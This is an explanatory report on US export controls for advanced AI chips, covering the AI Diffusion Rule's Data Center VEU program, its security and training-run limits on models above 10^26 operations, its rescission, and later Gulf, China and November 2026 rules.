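BIS asked NVEU applicants to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country. It suggested measuring ping time, which is how long a machine takes to answer a signal from a nearby secure server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a machine that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than about 300 km away. A slower reply is weak evidence that the machine is farther away, since network congestion could also cause the delay.

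Every 1 February and 1 August, an operator had to give BIS and other agencies an account of its chips for each facility, including those owned by its parents and subsidiaries. The account covered chips it had bought, moved, installed, lost, damaged or sold. One sentence describing the count seems to contain a drafting mistake by BIS. It excludes "countries not listed" among the favored group, which read literally would leave out the middle-group data centers that BIS was most worried about.

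The chip accounts came on top of the half-yearly reports from 2024, which had different due dates, so an operator would have had four deadlines a year. More importantly, BIS cut what the older reports had to cover. Operators no longer had to describe how customers were using their computing power, and only NVEUs had to list their customers. Officials would have learned more about where the chips were and less about how they were used. But operators had to log use and keep their records for five years, so BIS could still ask for more detail in an audit.

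**Building and network security.** BIS replaced its vague 2024 wording on NIST standards with a named security level, FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the US government's program for checking cloud services before federal agencies use them, and High is its strictest level, for systems where a breach could cause severe harm. BIS added nine controls from NIST's catalogue, including one that calls for testers to try to break into the building. It also banned windows in server rooms and required either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

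An outside assessor had to attest each year that the operator met the NIST requirements. The assessor had to be recognized by the FedRAMP office and have experience certifying a cloud provider at the High level. Few foreign data centers would have had a reason to seek this certification before, because it serves American agencies. BIS gave operators until 15 January 2026, a year after it published the rule, to meet these requirements and those on staff vetting. An operator could therefore have received chips months before an assessor had to confirm its security.

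**Delivery and disposal.** An operator had to agree with its chip supplier on a security plan for each shipment, use vetted carriers, record who held the chips at every stage, and inspect them on arrival. It had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering. When it retired chips, it had to wipe and dispose of them in a way that others could verify.

Anyone who could enter a data center without an escort had to pass vetting. BIS said operators should exclude people who had worked for a restricted country's government, military or intelligence services, or for a company on the Entity List. People who had worked for other companies based in restricted countries needed extra checks. An engineer from Brazil who had once spent a year at Huawei would be excluded, because Huawei is on the Entity List, but a Chinese engineer who had worked only in Germany would not be. BIS set no limit on how far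 back past jobs counted.

BIS also made operators responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for the activities described in part 744, for the armed forces or intelligence services of restricted countries, or to support human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance. It did not say how operators should detect these uses. If an operator broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide and deny it further chips.

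### A fixed standard instead of private letters

The Omani company could now read most of its obligations before it applied, and estimate the cost of the guards, audits and staff checks. Its bank and customers could read the obligations too. A company building its first data center also had a clearer way to qualify, since BIS would accept "a credible plan" in place of a record of compliance.

The standard was firmest for UVEUs, because BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days and to add no requirements at approval. For NVEUs, BIS kept some of its 2024 discretion and could add requirements based on the country's risks. Officials would still have had to judge whether a plan was credible or an investor had too much influence.

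A public standard made it harder for BIS to adjust its requirements to each case. Under the 2024 rule, BIS could have required less security at a hospital group's small data center than at a cloud company's large one, but Supplement No. 10 set the same requirements for both. Small operators had other routes to chips, such as the exception for orders below 26.9 million TPP. An operator a little too large for that exception would have had to pay for FedRAMP High or depend on its country's cap.

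### The industry's objections

The chip industry disliked the rule's design as much as its cost. In comments filed in April 2025, a month before BIS said it would not enforce the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called it "flawed" and asked for a "significant rethink". Its members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue and make money from exports, so its forecasts of lost sales are not neutral. However, some of its complaints can be checked against the rule.

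The association correctly objected that India and Luxembourg had the same cap, although India has more than 2,000 times as many people. BIS did not explain why it had ignored size. The NVEU route reduced the problem, since India could have had many NVEUs, each with its own limit. The association also objected that BIS had left NATO allies such as Poland and Czechia in the middle group, and had drawn up a new list of favored countries instead of using the groups already in the EAR. It counted more than twenty such allies, but the favored list leaves out 19 of NATO's 32 members.

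Another complaint was that one large cloud company could use up a country's cap and leave nothing for its rivals, though it could do this only by buying under ordinary licenses. BIS asked for a purchase order with each application and generally limited these licenses to one year, which would have discouraged companies from reserving chips they did not need. But a purchase order could be conditional on license approval, so a determined company could still have claimed part of the cap before its rivals.

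The Semiconductor Industry Association also warned that BIS would count the same chips several times. In its example, chips totaling 0.9 million TPP pass through factories in different countries and add 2.7 million TPP to the countries' combined totals. The example overstates the problem, because BIS had created a license exception for chips in production and did not count those shipments toward the caps. The association thought the exception was too narrow because it left out activities such as repair, and those shipments might still have needed licenses.

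The objection most relevant to the authorization was that UVEU status would create "a global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies. The percentage limits make this plausible. A company with 100 million TPP could put only 7 million in any one middle-group country, or about 440 H100s, hardly enough to justify the cost of the security standard. A company with fifty times the TPP could install 22,000 and would pay for many of the same procedures. Smaller American cloud companies could have applied for NVEU status instead, but would have needed a new approval for each country.

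BIS had argued that the controls would address only the most serious risks and leave most trade unaffected. The association replied that they covered ordinary computing products, including some for gaming, and that the burden would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba. It was too early for either side to have much evidence. The association had a stronger point when it asked whether BIS had the staff to enforce the rule while the government was cutting jobs. Officials would have had to track caps for about 120 countries, review chip accounts for every facility and negotiate arrangements with governments. BIS had also not defined "headquartered", which determined which companies could apply for UVEU status and which could not have chips at all.

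## Did the program ever limit training runs?

The chip limits in the AI Diffusion Rule would not have stopped companies from training very large models. In early 2025, an NVEU could install about 40,000 H100s in one country. Each H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips averaged 40 percent of that speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 73 days. BIS expected models trained with that much compute to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

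BIS therefore added two conditions to the published standard. Paragraph 7 of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* restricted where, and for which customers, an operator could train such a model. Paragraph 8 restricted where the operator could keep the model's weights. These conditions were the closest the program came to a rule on training runs, but BIS never enforced them.

### The models that BIS covered

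BIS defined the models in a new control list entry, ECCN 4E091, which covers the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. On its own, the entry required a license only for moving weights to another country or party. Paragraph 7 used the same definition to restrict training.

BIS used a simple neural network layer to show how to count operations. If the layer has N weights, running one piece of data through it takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6 × N × D operations. If the same formula held for a whole language model with a trillion weights, training would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The total includes fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, but not collecting and sorting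 the data.

BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay below the threshold by having a large model write the training data for a smaller one. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model as well.

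Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of them on data generated by a private model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The combined total is at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so ECCN 4E091 covers the new model, although the company used less than half the threshold to train it.

BIS used compute as an indirect measure of capability because, for a given model design, more compute generally produces a better model, and because developers set a compute budget before training. It chose 10²⁶ as the threshold because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little. BIS said it would consider other measures if better ones appeared.

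The entry excluded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS knew of no such model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It decided that, for now, their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks.

ECCN 4E091 also excluded closed models that were no better than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. To apply this exclusion, officials or the developer had to estimate how much compute the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. The control did not cover closed models trained with less compute than that. If someone in any country published a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold for closed models would in effect rise from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶.

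Companies could also train an open-weight model further and keep the new version private. The new version stayed outside the control if the extra training took no more than the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the compute needed to match the best open model. In the preamble, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.

### What paragraph 7 prohibited

Paragraph 7 barred an operator from training a covered model without BIS's authorization if the data center was outside the favored countries. It also barred an operator from renting out chips to train such a model for a customer headquartered outside those countries, wherever the data center was. BIS did not say how it would decide whether to authorize a run.

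BIS imposed the location condition to keep the largest clusters in countries with a low risk of diversion. It applied even to an American company training its own model in its own building in India. The ban covered training "in whole or in part", so the company could not do 90 percent of the run in Japan and the rest in India.

When a customer rents chips and starts the job itself, the operator is not obviously the one training the model. Paragraph 7 seems to treat renting out chips as training, since it refers to an operator that trains a model "as" a rental service. If it didn't, the location condition would cover only operators' own models, and a US customer could rent chips in India for any training run.

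The ban also applied to an operator's parents and subsidiaries. Read literally, it covered their data centers in the United States. An American cloud company with UVEU status could not have rented chips in Texas to an Indian company for a covered run, while a competitor without that status could have done so after asking the customer some questions. An American company that wanted to build in Oman might therefore have had to give up business at home.

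Paragraph 7, however, applied only to operators in the program. An Omani company that bought its chips under ordinary licenses had made no promise under Supplement No. 10. Oman's cap of about 50,000 H100s was enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months at the same 40 percent speed. BIS could have added a training limit to those licenses, but the rule did not require one.

An operator could fine-tune a covered model anywhere in the program, and for any customer, if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit was 5 × 10²⁵. BIS did not say whether several rounds of fine-tuning counted together, so it is unclear whether an operator could do two rounds of 20 percent each.

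Read literally, paragraph 7 could also be stricter about fine-tuning a model just below the threshold than one above it, which BIS probably did not intend. Suppose a closed model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and an Indian data center added 10²⁵ more. The total would reach 10²⁶, so the data center would have trained part of a covered model. The allowance for fine-tuning would not apply, because ECCN 4E091 did not cover the model when the work began. So paragraph 7 prohibited adding 11 percent to this model but allowed adding 25 percent to a larger one.

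Paragraph 7 let operators rent out chips for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. It also let them offer access through an application programming interface (API), through which customers send requests to a model without receiving its weights. Customers from any country could use these services, subject to the other conditions, such as the ban on work for Chinese military and intelligence bodies.

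BIS added that inference and API access would be prohibited only if "equivalent restrictions" applied to computing in the United States. This assured foreign operators that the program would not put them at a disadvantage to American data centers in running models, but BIS made no such promise about training.

The inference exemption fit poorly with the way BIS counted operations. An Indian company could rent chips from an approved operator to generate training data, which is inference, and then train a covered model on that data somewhere else. The developer might have to count the operations used to generate the data toward the model's total, but paragraph 7 expressly allowed the operator to sell the computing power for them.

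### Storing the weights

Weights are easier to divert than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS thought even one theft could be extremely harmful, since the thief would have the model permanently. It therefore required a license to send covered weights to any country. Reviewers would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the favored countries. Companies based in the favored countries could use a license exception if they met security conditions.

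The control also applied to models trained abroad. BIS treated the chips in a foreign data center as major components of a plant and the weights as the plant's product, so if the chips were subject to the EAR, the weights were too. An Indian company that trained a covered model on Nvidia chips in India would have needed a license to send the weights to a partner in Singapore.

Under paragraph 8, an approved operator could keep covered weights in any favored country. It could also keep them in a middle-group country if a company based in a favored country owned or operated the building and the building met the standard's security requirements. No operator could keep them in a restricted country.

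Paragraph 8 took away much of what paragraph 7 allowed. An Omani company with NVEU status could offer inference and fine-tuning under paragraph 7, but both require having the model's weights on the machines. If no company from a favored country owned or operated its data centers, it could not store the weights of a covered closed model, though a French cloud company with a data center in Oman could. The Omani company could still serve open-weight models and closed models below the threshold.

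Supplement No. 10 also required technical protection for covered weights. Operators had to store them on devices that no other organization used and limit the outgoing data rate of every connection that could reach the weights. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, reviewed API through it. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, that threshold is about 63,000 bytes a second. An ordinary home internet connection is much faster, so in practice nearly all access would have had to go through such an API.

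The supplement ended by exempting the "intentional publication" of weights, data or code from all its provisions. A company could therefore publish the weights of its largest model online, where a Chinese company could download them, even though an approved operator could not have stored the same weights for an Indian bank in a data center that the bank owned and ran in Mumbai.

The exemption may not have protected the training run before publication. A model's weights are unpublished during training, so ECCN 4E091 would apply once the run reached the threshold. An Indian laboratory that rented chips in Japan and planned to release the finished model publicly could argue that barring the run would prevent publication. The operator could reply that BIS had exempted publishing but had not mentioned training. The text supports either reading, so a cautious operator would have asked BIS first.

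### Renting compute to foreign companies

Export controls generally don't cover remote access to chips. BIS had worried about this since at least October 2023, when it acknowledged that Chinese companies might rent computing power to get around the chip controls. In January 2025 it addressed the problem by focusing on model weights, which the cloud provider hands to the customer at the end of a training run. If the customer then sends the weights abroad, that is an export.

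BIS added this situation to its red flags, which are warning signs that a sale may lead to a violation. Under Red Flag 28, renting out computing power to train a covered model created a "substantial risk" of an unlicensed export if the customer or its ultimate parent was based outside the favored countries. If such an export followed, the provider could be guilty of aiding it. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

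In the preamble, BIS described an American cloud provider whose customer is the US subsidiary of a foreign company. *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reverses the roles and describes the subsidiary as renting out the computing power.

Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin wrote in an article on Mondaq that the rule created a presumption that some rentals would result in an unauthorized export, and so in effect restricted cloud services for companies in China. They expected this restriction to end once BIS rescinded the rule. A nervous provider might have treated the rule that way, but Red Flag 28 did not prohibit the rentals, and a customer that kept its model weights in the United States would not have exported anything.

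The rule contained a firmer restriction for companies that bought chips under the license exception for favored countries. They had to certify that they would not rent those chips out to train covered models for certain foreign customers without BIS's permission. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only once the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS used slightly different wording each time it dealt with rented training compute:

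| Provision | Who had to follow it | Which customers it covered | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 7 | Operators with UVEU or NVEU status | Those headquartered outside the favored countries | Refuse a covered run unless BIS authorizes it |
| License-exception certificate | Owners of chips bought under the exception | Those headquartered or located outside the favored countries, or with an ultimate parent there | Refuse a covered run unless BIS authorizes it |
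| Red Flag 28 | Providers of computing services | Those headquartered outside the favored countries, or with an ultimate parent there | Ask about export plans, and see that someone applies for any license needed |

Paragraph 7 did not mention ultimate parents, so an Indian group's subsidiary with its headquarters in Tokyo could arguably have rented chips in Japan for a covered run. The certificate would have stopped an operator from using chips bought under the exception, but not chips it already owned when the rule took effect.

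### One training run, four customers

Suppose a French cloud company with UVEU status has one data center in Japan, a favored country, and another in India, which is in the middle group. Four customers, based in the United States, Japan, India and China, each want to rent chips to train the same closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Assume that no open-weight model has raised the threshold and that BIS has given no special authorization.

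| Customer's headquarters | Data center in Japan | Data center in India |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed | Barred by the location |
| Japan | Allowed | Barred by the location |
| India | Barred by the customer's headquarters | Barred by both |
| China | Barred by the customer's headquarters | Barred by both |

Even if the jobs used identical code, data and chips, the operator in Japan could accept the American and Japanese customers but would have to refuse the other two. In India it would have to refuse all four, including an American company that could have trained the same model in Ohio without permission.

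Paragraph 7 treated Indian and Chinese customers alike, although under the chip rules an Indian company could buy thousands of chips and a Chinese company faced a presumption of denial. For covered training runs, BIS distinguished only between the favored countries and all others, so even a Polish customer would have been treated the same as a Chinese one.

Small changes to the example produce different results:

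- **A smaller run.** With 9 × 10²⁵ operations, paragraph 7 would allow all eight combinations, including the Chinese customer in India. Other rules might still stop it, for instance if the customer were on the Entity List.
- **A different use.** If the customers wanted the same chips for inference, paragraph 7 would again allow all eight.
- **Ownership in place of rental.** If the Indian company had NVEU status and owned the data center in Japan, it could apparently train the model there for itself. The location would be acceptable, and the headquarters condition applied only to rental customers.
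- **A better open-weight model.** If matching the best open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, ECCN 4E091 would no longer cover the run, and paragraph 7 would allow it for every customer in both places.

The amount of compute therefore determined whether paragraph 7 applied to a training run. For runs above the threshold, the locations of the data center and the customer's headquarters determined whether the operator could go ahead. A rule that didn't depend on nationality could have used the same threshold, but it would have had to treat the Japanese and Indian customers alike.

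BIS justified the threshold by what models of this size might do, such as help people without expertise make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also hoped that slowing the spread of these models would give developers time to create safety measures. The American customer in Japan did not have to test its model for these abilities before or after training, and the operator did not have to ask for results. The only assessment of capability in these provisions was the benchmark comparison with open-weight models, which could exempt a model from the control but could not stop a run. BIS could have required a safety test as a condition of authorizing one of the six barred runs, but the rule did not require it to.

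## Was the program used, and why was it dropped?

BIS probably never approved a data center under the program. A general web search and a search of news reports from November 2026 found no approved data center. BIS would have added any approved operator to the public list in Supplement No. 7 to part 748 of the EAR. The searches did not cover that list, BIS's notices or operators' own statements, so they could have missed an approval that the press did not report.

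The program also had little time to produce approvals. BIS replaced the October 2024 version after 103 days, and 120 days later it announced that it would not enforce the replacement. In those first 103 days, the Omani company would have needed to write its security plan, persuade its government to open talks with Washington and win a unanimous vote from the review committee.

The government prepared for shipments under the program. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to companies that file export declarations, introduced separate codes for UVEU and NVEU shipments and referred filers to Supplement No. 7 for the approved companies and items. The codes show that officials expected to use the program, but they don't show whether anyone shipped under it.

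US officials had expected applications mostly from the Middle East, but the most likely applicants there got approval to buy chips another way. In 2025 the United States approved G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). The GB300 is newer and faster than the H100. With Data Center VEU status, neither company would have needed separate permission for these purchases.

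### The decision of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, gave the instruction to enforcement officials. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS planned to publish a formal rescission in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and to write a replacement rule later. BIS took another 18 months to remove the rule, although many headlines that week said the government had already rescinded it.

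The Commerce Department gave two main reasons for rescinding the AI diffusion rule. The first was its effect on American companies. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and imposed "burdensome new regulatory requirements". The second was diplomatic, because the rule had given dozens of countries "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had made a similar point to a Senate committee the week before, saying that 120 countries had learned they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission welcomed the decision, as some EU member states had been in the middle group.

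These reasons mainly concern the country groups and the caps. "Burdensome" could also describe the security standard for data centers, but Commerce did not argue that operators were unable to protect chips or monitor their customers. It also did not single out the limit on training runs. Commerce seems to have dropped the authorization because BIS had rewritten it as part of an unpopular rule.

The administration also planned to negotiate access country by country, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, and Nvidia and AMD announced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia within hours. A public standard that any qualified operator could meet would have left the government with less to offer in such negotiations.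 That may be one reason the program was dropped, though Commerce did not say so.

### Eighteen months of unenforced rules

An announcement does not amend the EAR, so the January 2025 text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. BIS continued to enforce the older controls. According to its July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the EAR required a license for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS enforced that requirement only for countries covered by the 2023 rule and companies subject to the headquarters test.

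Three buyers of the same large order of H100s show the difference:

| Buyer | What the EAR text required | What BIS enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Warsaw | A license, counted against Poland's cap | Nothing |
| Omani company in Muscat | A license, counted against Oman's cap | A license, without the cap |
| Chinese company's data center in Germany | A license, with a presumption of denial | The same |

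The Polish company relied on a policy that BIS could have changed without amending the EAR. BIS repeated the policy in guidance of 31 May 2026. When it removed the text in November, it wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reported.

Data Center VEU did not work well under this arrangement. Officials can suspend a prohibition by not enforcing it, but an authorization is useful only if they act on applications. The January rule had replaced the October 2024 version in the EAR, and BIS intended to withdraw the January rule. It is unclear whether BIS would have accepted an application.

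Few operators had a reason to seek the authorization. The Polish company didn't need one. The Omani company needed licenses, but other buyers could no longer use up its country's cap. The authorization would have saved it some license applications but required it to meet FedRAMP High and accept the limit on training runs. BIS therefore required no operator to refuse a job under paragraph 7 during these 18 months.

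### New guidance on diversion

BIS published three documents alongside its announcement. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating the EAR, because companies had probably developed or made the chips in breach of US controls. The other two dealt with the problems that Data Center VEU had addressed through operators' promises.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) told sellers how to recognize a suspicious order. The warning signs included:

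- a sudden jump in the size of a customer's orders;
- a residential address;
- no final address for delivery or installation;
- a data center that could not confirm it had the infrastructure to run the chips.

Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule* and Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce rescinds Biden administration's AI diffusion export control rule* give these examples, among others. According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), the list was not exhaustive, and BIS meant it to supplement the know-your-customer guidance already in the EAR.

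BIS also called for closer checks on data centers above 10 megawatts. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run about 980 servers, or 7,800 chips, if none of the power went to cooling. The Omani company's 8,000 H100s would exceed 10 megawatts in a single building, but not if the company split them equally between Muscat and Salalah.

These checks could catch a front company that planned to resell its chips, since a buyer without power or cooling probably won't install 8,000 of them. But a real data center would pass easily, whatever its customers were doing. The guidance also relied on sellers, who learn most of what they know about a buyer before delivery, whereas Data Center VEU would have required the operator to account for its chips every six months.

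### A policy on training for Chinese companies

The third document was a policy statement about training AI models. It was based on part 744 of the EAR, which requires a license for exports that the seller knows will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries. BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for companies headquartered in a restricted country could be a sign of such use.

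Suppose the Omani company rents chips to a firm in Beijing that wants to train a model. The policy could affect three parties:

- **The seller of the chips** might need a license if it knew about the plan. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* notes that the policy covered training "for or on behalf of" the Beijing firm, which the law firm took to include indirect arrangements.
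- **An American engineer** who helped with the training could face the same restrictions, since they also applied to "support" from US persons, according to Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused*.
- **The Omani company** could end up on the Entity List if the model could support weapons or military intelligence. BIS said it might do this even when the company had not violated the EAR.

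The third threat was the most powerful, because a cloud company on the Entity List would struggle to buy American chips again. Crowell & Moring compared it to a "secondary sanction", in which a government punishes foreigners for conduct that its own law does not directly prohibit. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* notes that BIS specifically mentioned cloud providers outside the United States, whereas its earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only American ones.

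BIS had replaced paragraph 7's limit with a warning based on the customer's headquarters and the model's possible military use. The warning reached further than paragraph 7 in some ways, because it could affect any cloud provider in the world, including one that had never asked BIS for anything, and the law firms' accounts mention no minimum amount of compute. But an Indian customer could train a model with 10²⁷ operations without falling under the warning, while a much smaller run for a Chinese customer could fall under it. Whether anyone had broken the rules would still depend on what they knew about the model's purpose.

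### Deals with the Gulf

The first arrangement of this kind came before Data Center VEU. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and a binding agreement meant to assure the American and Emirati governments that the two companies would develop AI securely and responsibly. The announcement described these commitments only in general terms and mentioned no limit on training runs.

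The United States reached a wider AI agreement with the UAE in May 2025, followed by a memorandum with Saudi Arabia six months later. A 2026 law-firm overview on Mondaq says that the Gulf deals carried "strict security and reporting requirements" for a select group of companies. That description would also fit the published standard in Supplement No. 10, but the overview does not list the requirements, so readers cannot compare the two or tell whether G42 had to report its customers.

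BIS turned part of the UAE agreement into a regulation in July 2026. It moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, alongside close American allies. This would normally have ended the license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted named recipients. The exempt recipients are Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

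This looks much like Data Center VEU, since BIS again names approved recipients on a public list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls it an entity-specific approval framework. It has fewer conditions, however. BIS did not mention customer lists, security audits, regular chip counts or limits on training runs in its explanation of the rule. BIS did warn that part 744 still applied, so approved companies cannot help design missiles, and the policy on training for Chinese companies remains relevant.

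The exemption applies only if all the "end users" are approved. If cloud customers counted as end users, G42 could rent its chips only to other companies on the list. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, which suggests that a customer who connects over the internet does not count. BIS did not discuss whether cloud customers are end users.

The two Emirati companies' approval lasts until 6 April 2027, and if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to BIS to keep it. The rule does not specify what becoming a U.S. company would involve. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. Park expected the uncertainty to last as long as the United States saw a commercial interest and no evidence of risk.

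G42 and Core42 have a narrower approval than the American companies. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status*, they can receive chips but cannot use Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception for other sensitive goods. The American companies can use it, and BIS gave thermal cameras for guarding data centers as an example of what they could import. For MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, BIS promised only to review license applications favorably.

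Saudi Arabia's access is less secure than the UAE's. Humain depends on a license that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park thought it "may be ephemeral". She suggested that the UAE's defense partnership with Washington and the American export-control officer stationed there might explain the difference. The officer can help with some of the tasks Data Center VEU had asked operators to do, such as tracing chips, but counting servers would not show what a customer had trained on them.

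### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also tried to increase foreign demand for American AI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy and an executive order that led to the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and software to foreign customers. The order required participating companies to comply with existing export controls, but it did not create a new security standard for foreign data centers or limit training runs. Joining did not remove the need for a license, so a company selling to Oman would still have had to apply for one.

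### H200 chips for China

The most detailed conditions of this period applied to China, where no data center had been eligible for the authorization. In December 2025 the administration decided to allow exports of some advanced chips to Chinese customers, and BIS published the terms in January 2026. To get case-by-case review, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X both qualified.

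The easier review covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An H200 shipped to China from a warehouse in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial. So did an H200 for a Chinese company's data center in Oman, which meant the company had a better chance of getting the chips in China than in Oman.

An exporter also had to certify that the sales would not delay any American customer's orders for advanced chips or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau could not exceed half of the total shipped to users in the United States since the model went on sale. If American users had received 640,000 H200s, for example, exporters could send up to 320,000 to China, about as many as one NVEU could have installed in a country by 2027.

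Before each shipment left the country, an independent American laboratory had to test a sample of the chips. The laboratory could not own a stake in any of the companies involved. It confirmed the chips' performance so that nobody could export a faster chip as an H200, but it did not test models.

The conditions on customers came closest to those of Data Center VEU. The exporter had to describe the Chinese recipient's physical security and its know-your-customer checks, which had to keep out military users and companies on the Entity List. The exporter also had to give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries. A cloud provider in Shanghai would have to name its Chinese customers, and therefore nearly all its customers, but not a French one. The October 2024 rule required an operator to list every customer.

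The exporter made these certifications, using information from the Chinese company. Under Data Center VEU, the operator signed its own statement and agreed to let US officials inspect its sites. BIS said in January 2026 that it would routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it did not require the recipient to accept inspections.

BIS did not limit the size of models trained on the chips, but it restricted who could receive or use those models. If the recipient rented out computing power, the exporter had to verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers would transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named on the license, unless BIS agreed. They also could not give prohibited parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Unlike the January 2025 control on weights, this condition had no threshold, so it covered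 a small speech-recognition model as well as a chatbot trained with 10²⁶ operations.

The condition also did not exempt publication. Several Chinese laboratories release their models' weights for anyone to download, and most people who download them would not be named on a license. Read literally, the condition would require a laboratory that rented H200s in Shanghai to get BIS's permission before releasing a model openly, although BIS had exempted publication from the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier.

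## What replaced it in November 2026?

BIS removed the January 2025 text, including the Data Center VEU, with an interim final rule, which can take effect before public comment. BIS filed the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and published it on 19 November. It took effect that day, with comments due by 19 January 2027.

The rule deals mainly with Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips but can rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips while sales to China fell. It attributes much of this to data centers built to serve Chinese customers, and some to probable smuggling. Import rankings cannot show how much computing power went to those data centers or was smuggled.

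BIS (2026) unusually stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale (2026), in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, interprets this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, though the press release does not mention the scandal. The Vanguard USA reported that Huang had resigned days earlier amid allegations about a Chinese spy linked to the customer Megaspeed.

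The press release and the rule also use "super intelligence (SI)" where older rules used "artificial intelligence". The chips covered are still those in ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090. The term does not refer to machines more intelligent than people, since the rule's "SI tools" include software that recommends products to shoppers.

### What BIS removed

Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives a detailed list of the deletions. He writes an investment newsletter and was recommending Nvidia's shares, but law firms confirm the main items. BIS removed:

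- the Data Center VEU provisions in section 748.15 of the EAR;
- ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, and the provision that extended it to weights trained abroad on American chips;
- Red Flag 28, the warning about renting out computing power for covered training runs;
- the license exceptions for favored countries and for small orders;
- the three groups of countries, the caps and the worldwide license requirement.

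BIS seems to have removed the whole authorization without bringing back the October 2024 version. Gayed also refers to the deletion of the authorization's "cap structure", which could mean that BIS removed only the limits on chips, but Holland & Knight lists the Data Center VEU itself among the removed provisions, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the whole program. Canceling the January rule could in principle have restored the October 2024 version, but that version had no separate text left in the EAR because BIS had rewritten it as UVEU and NVEU status.

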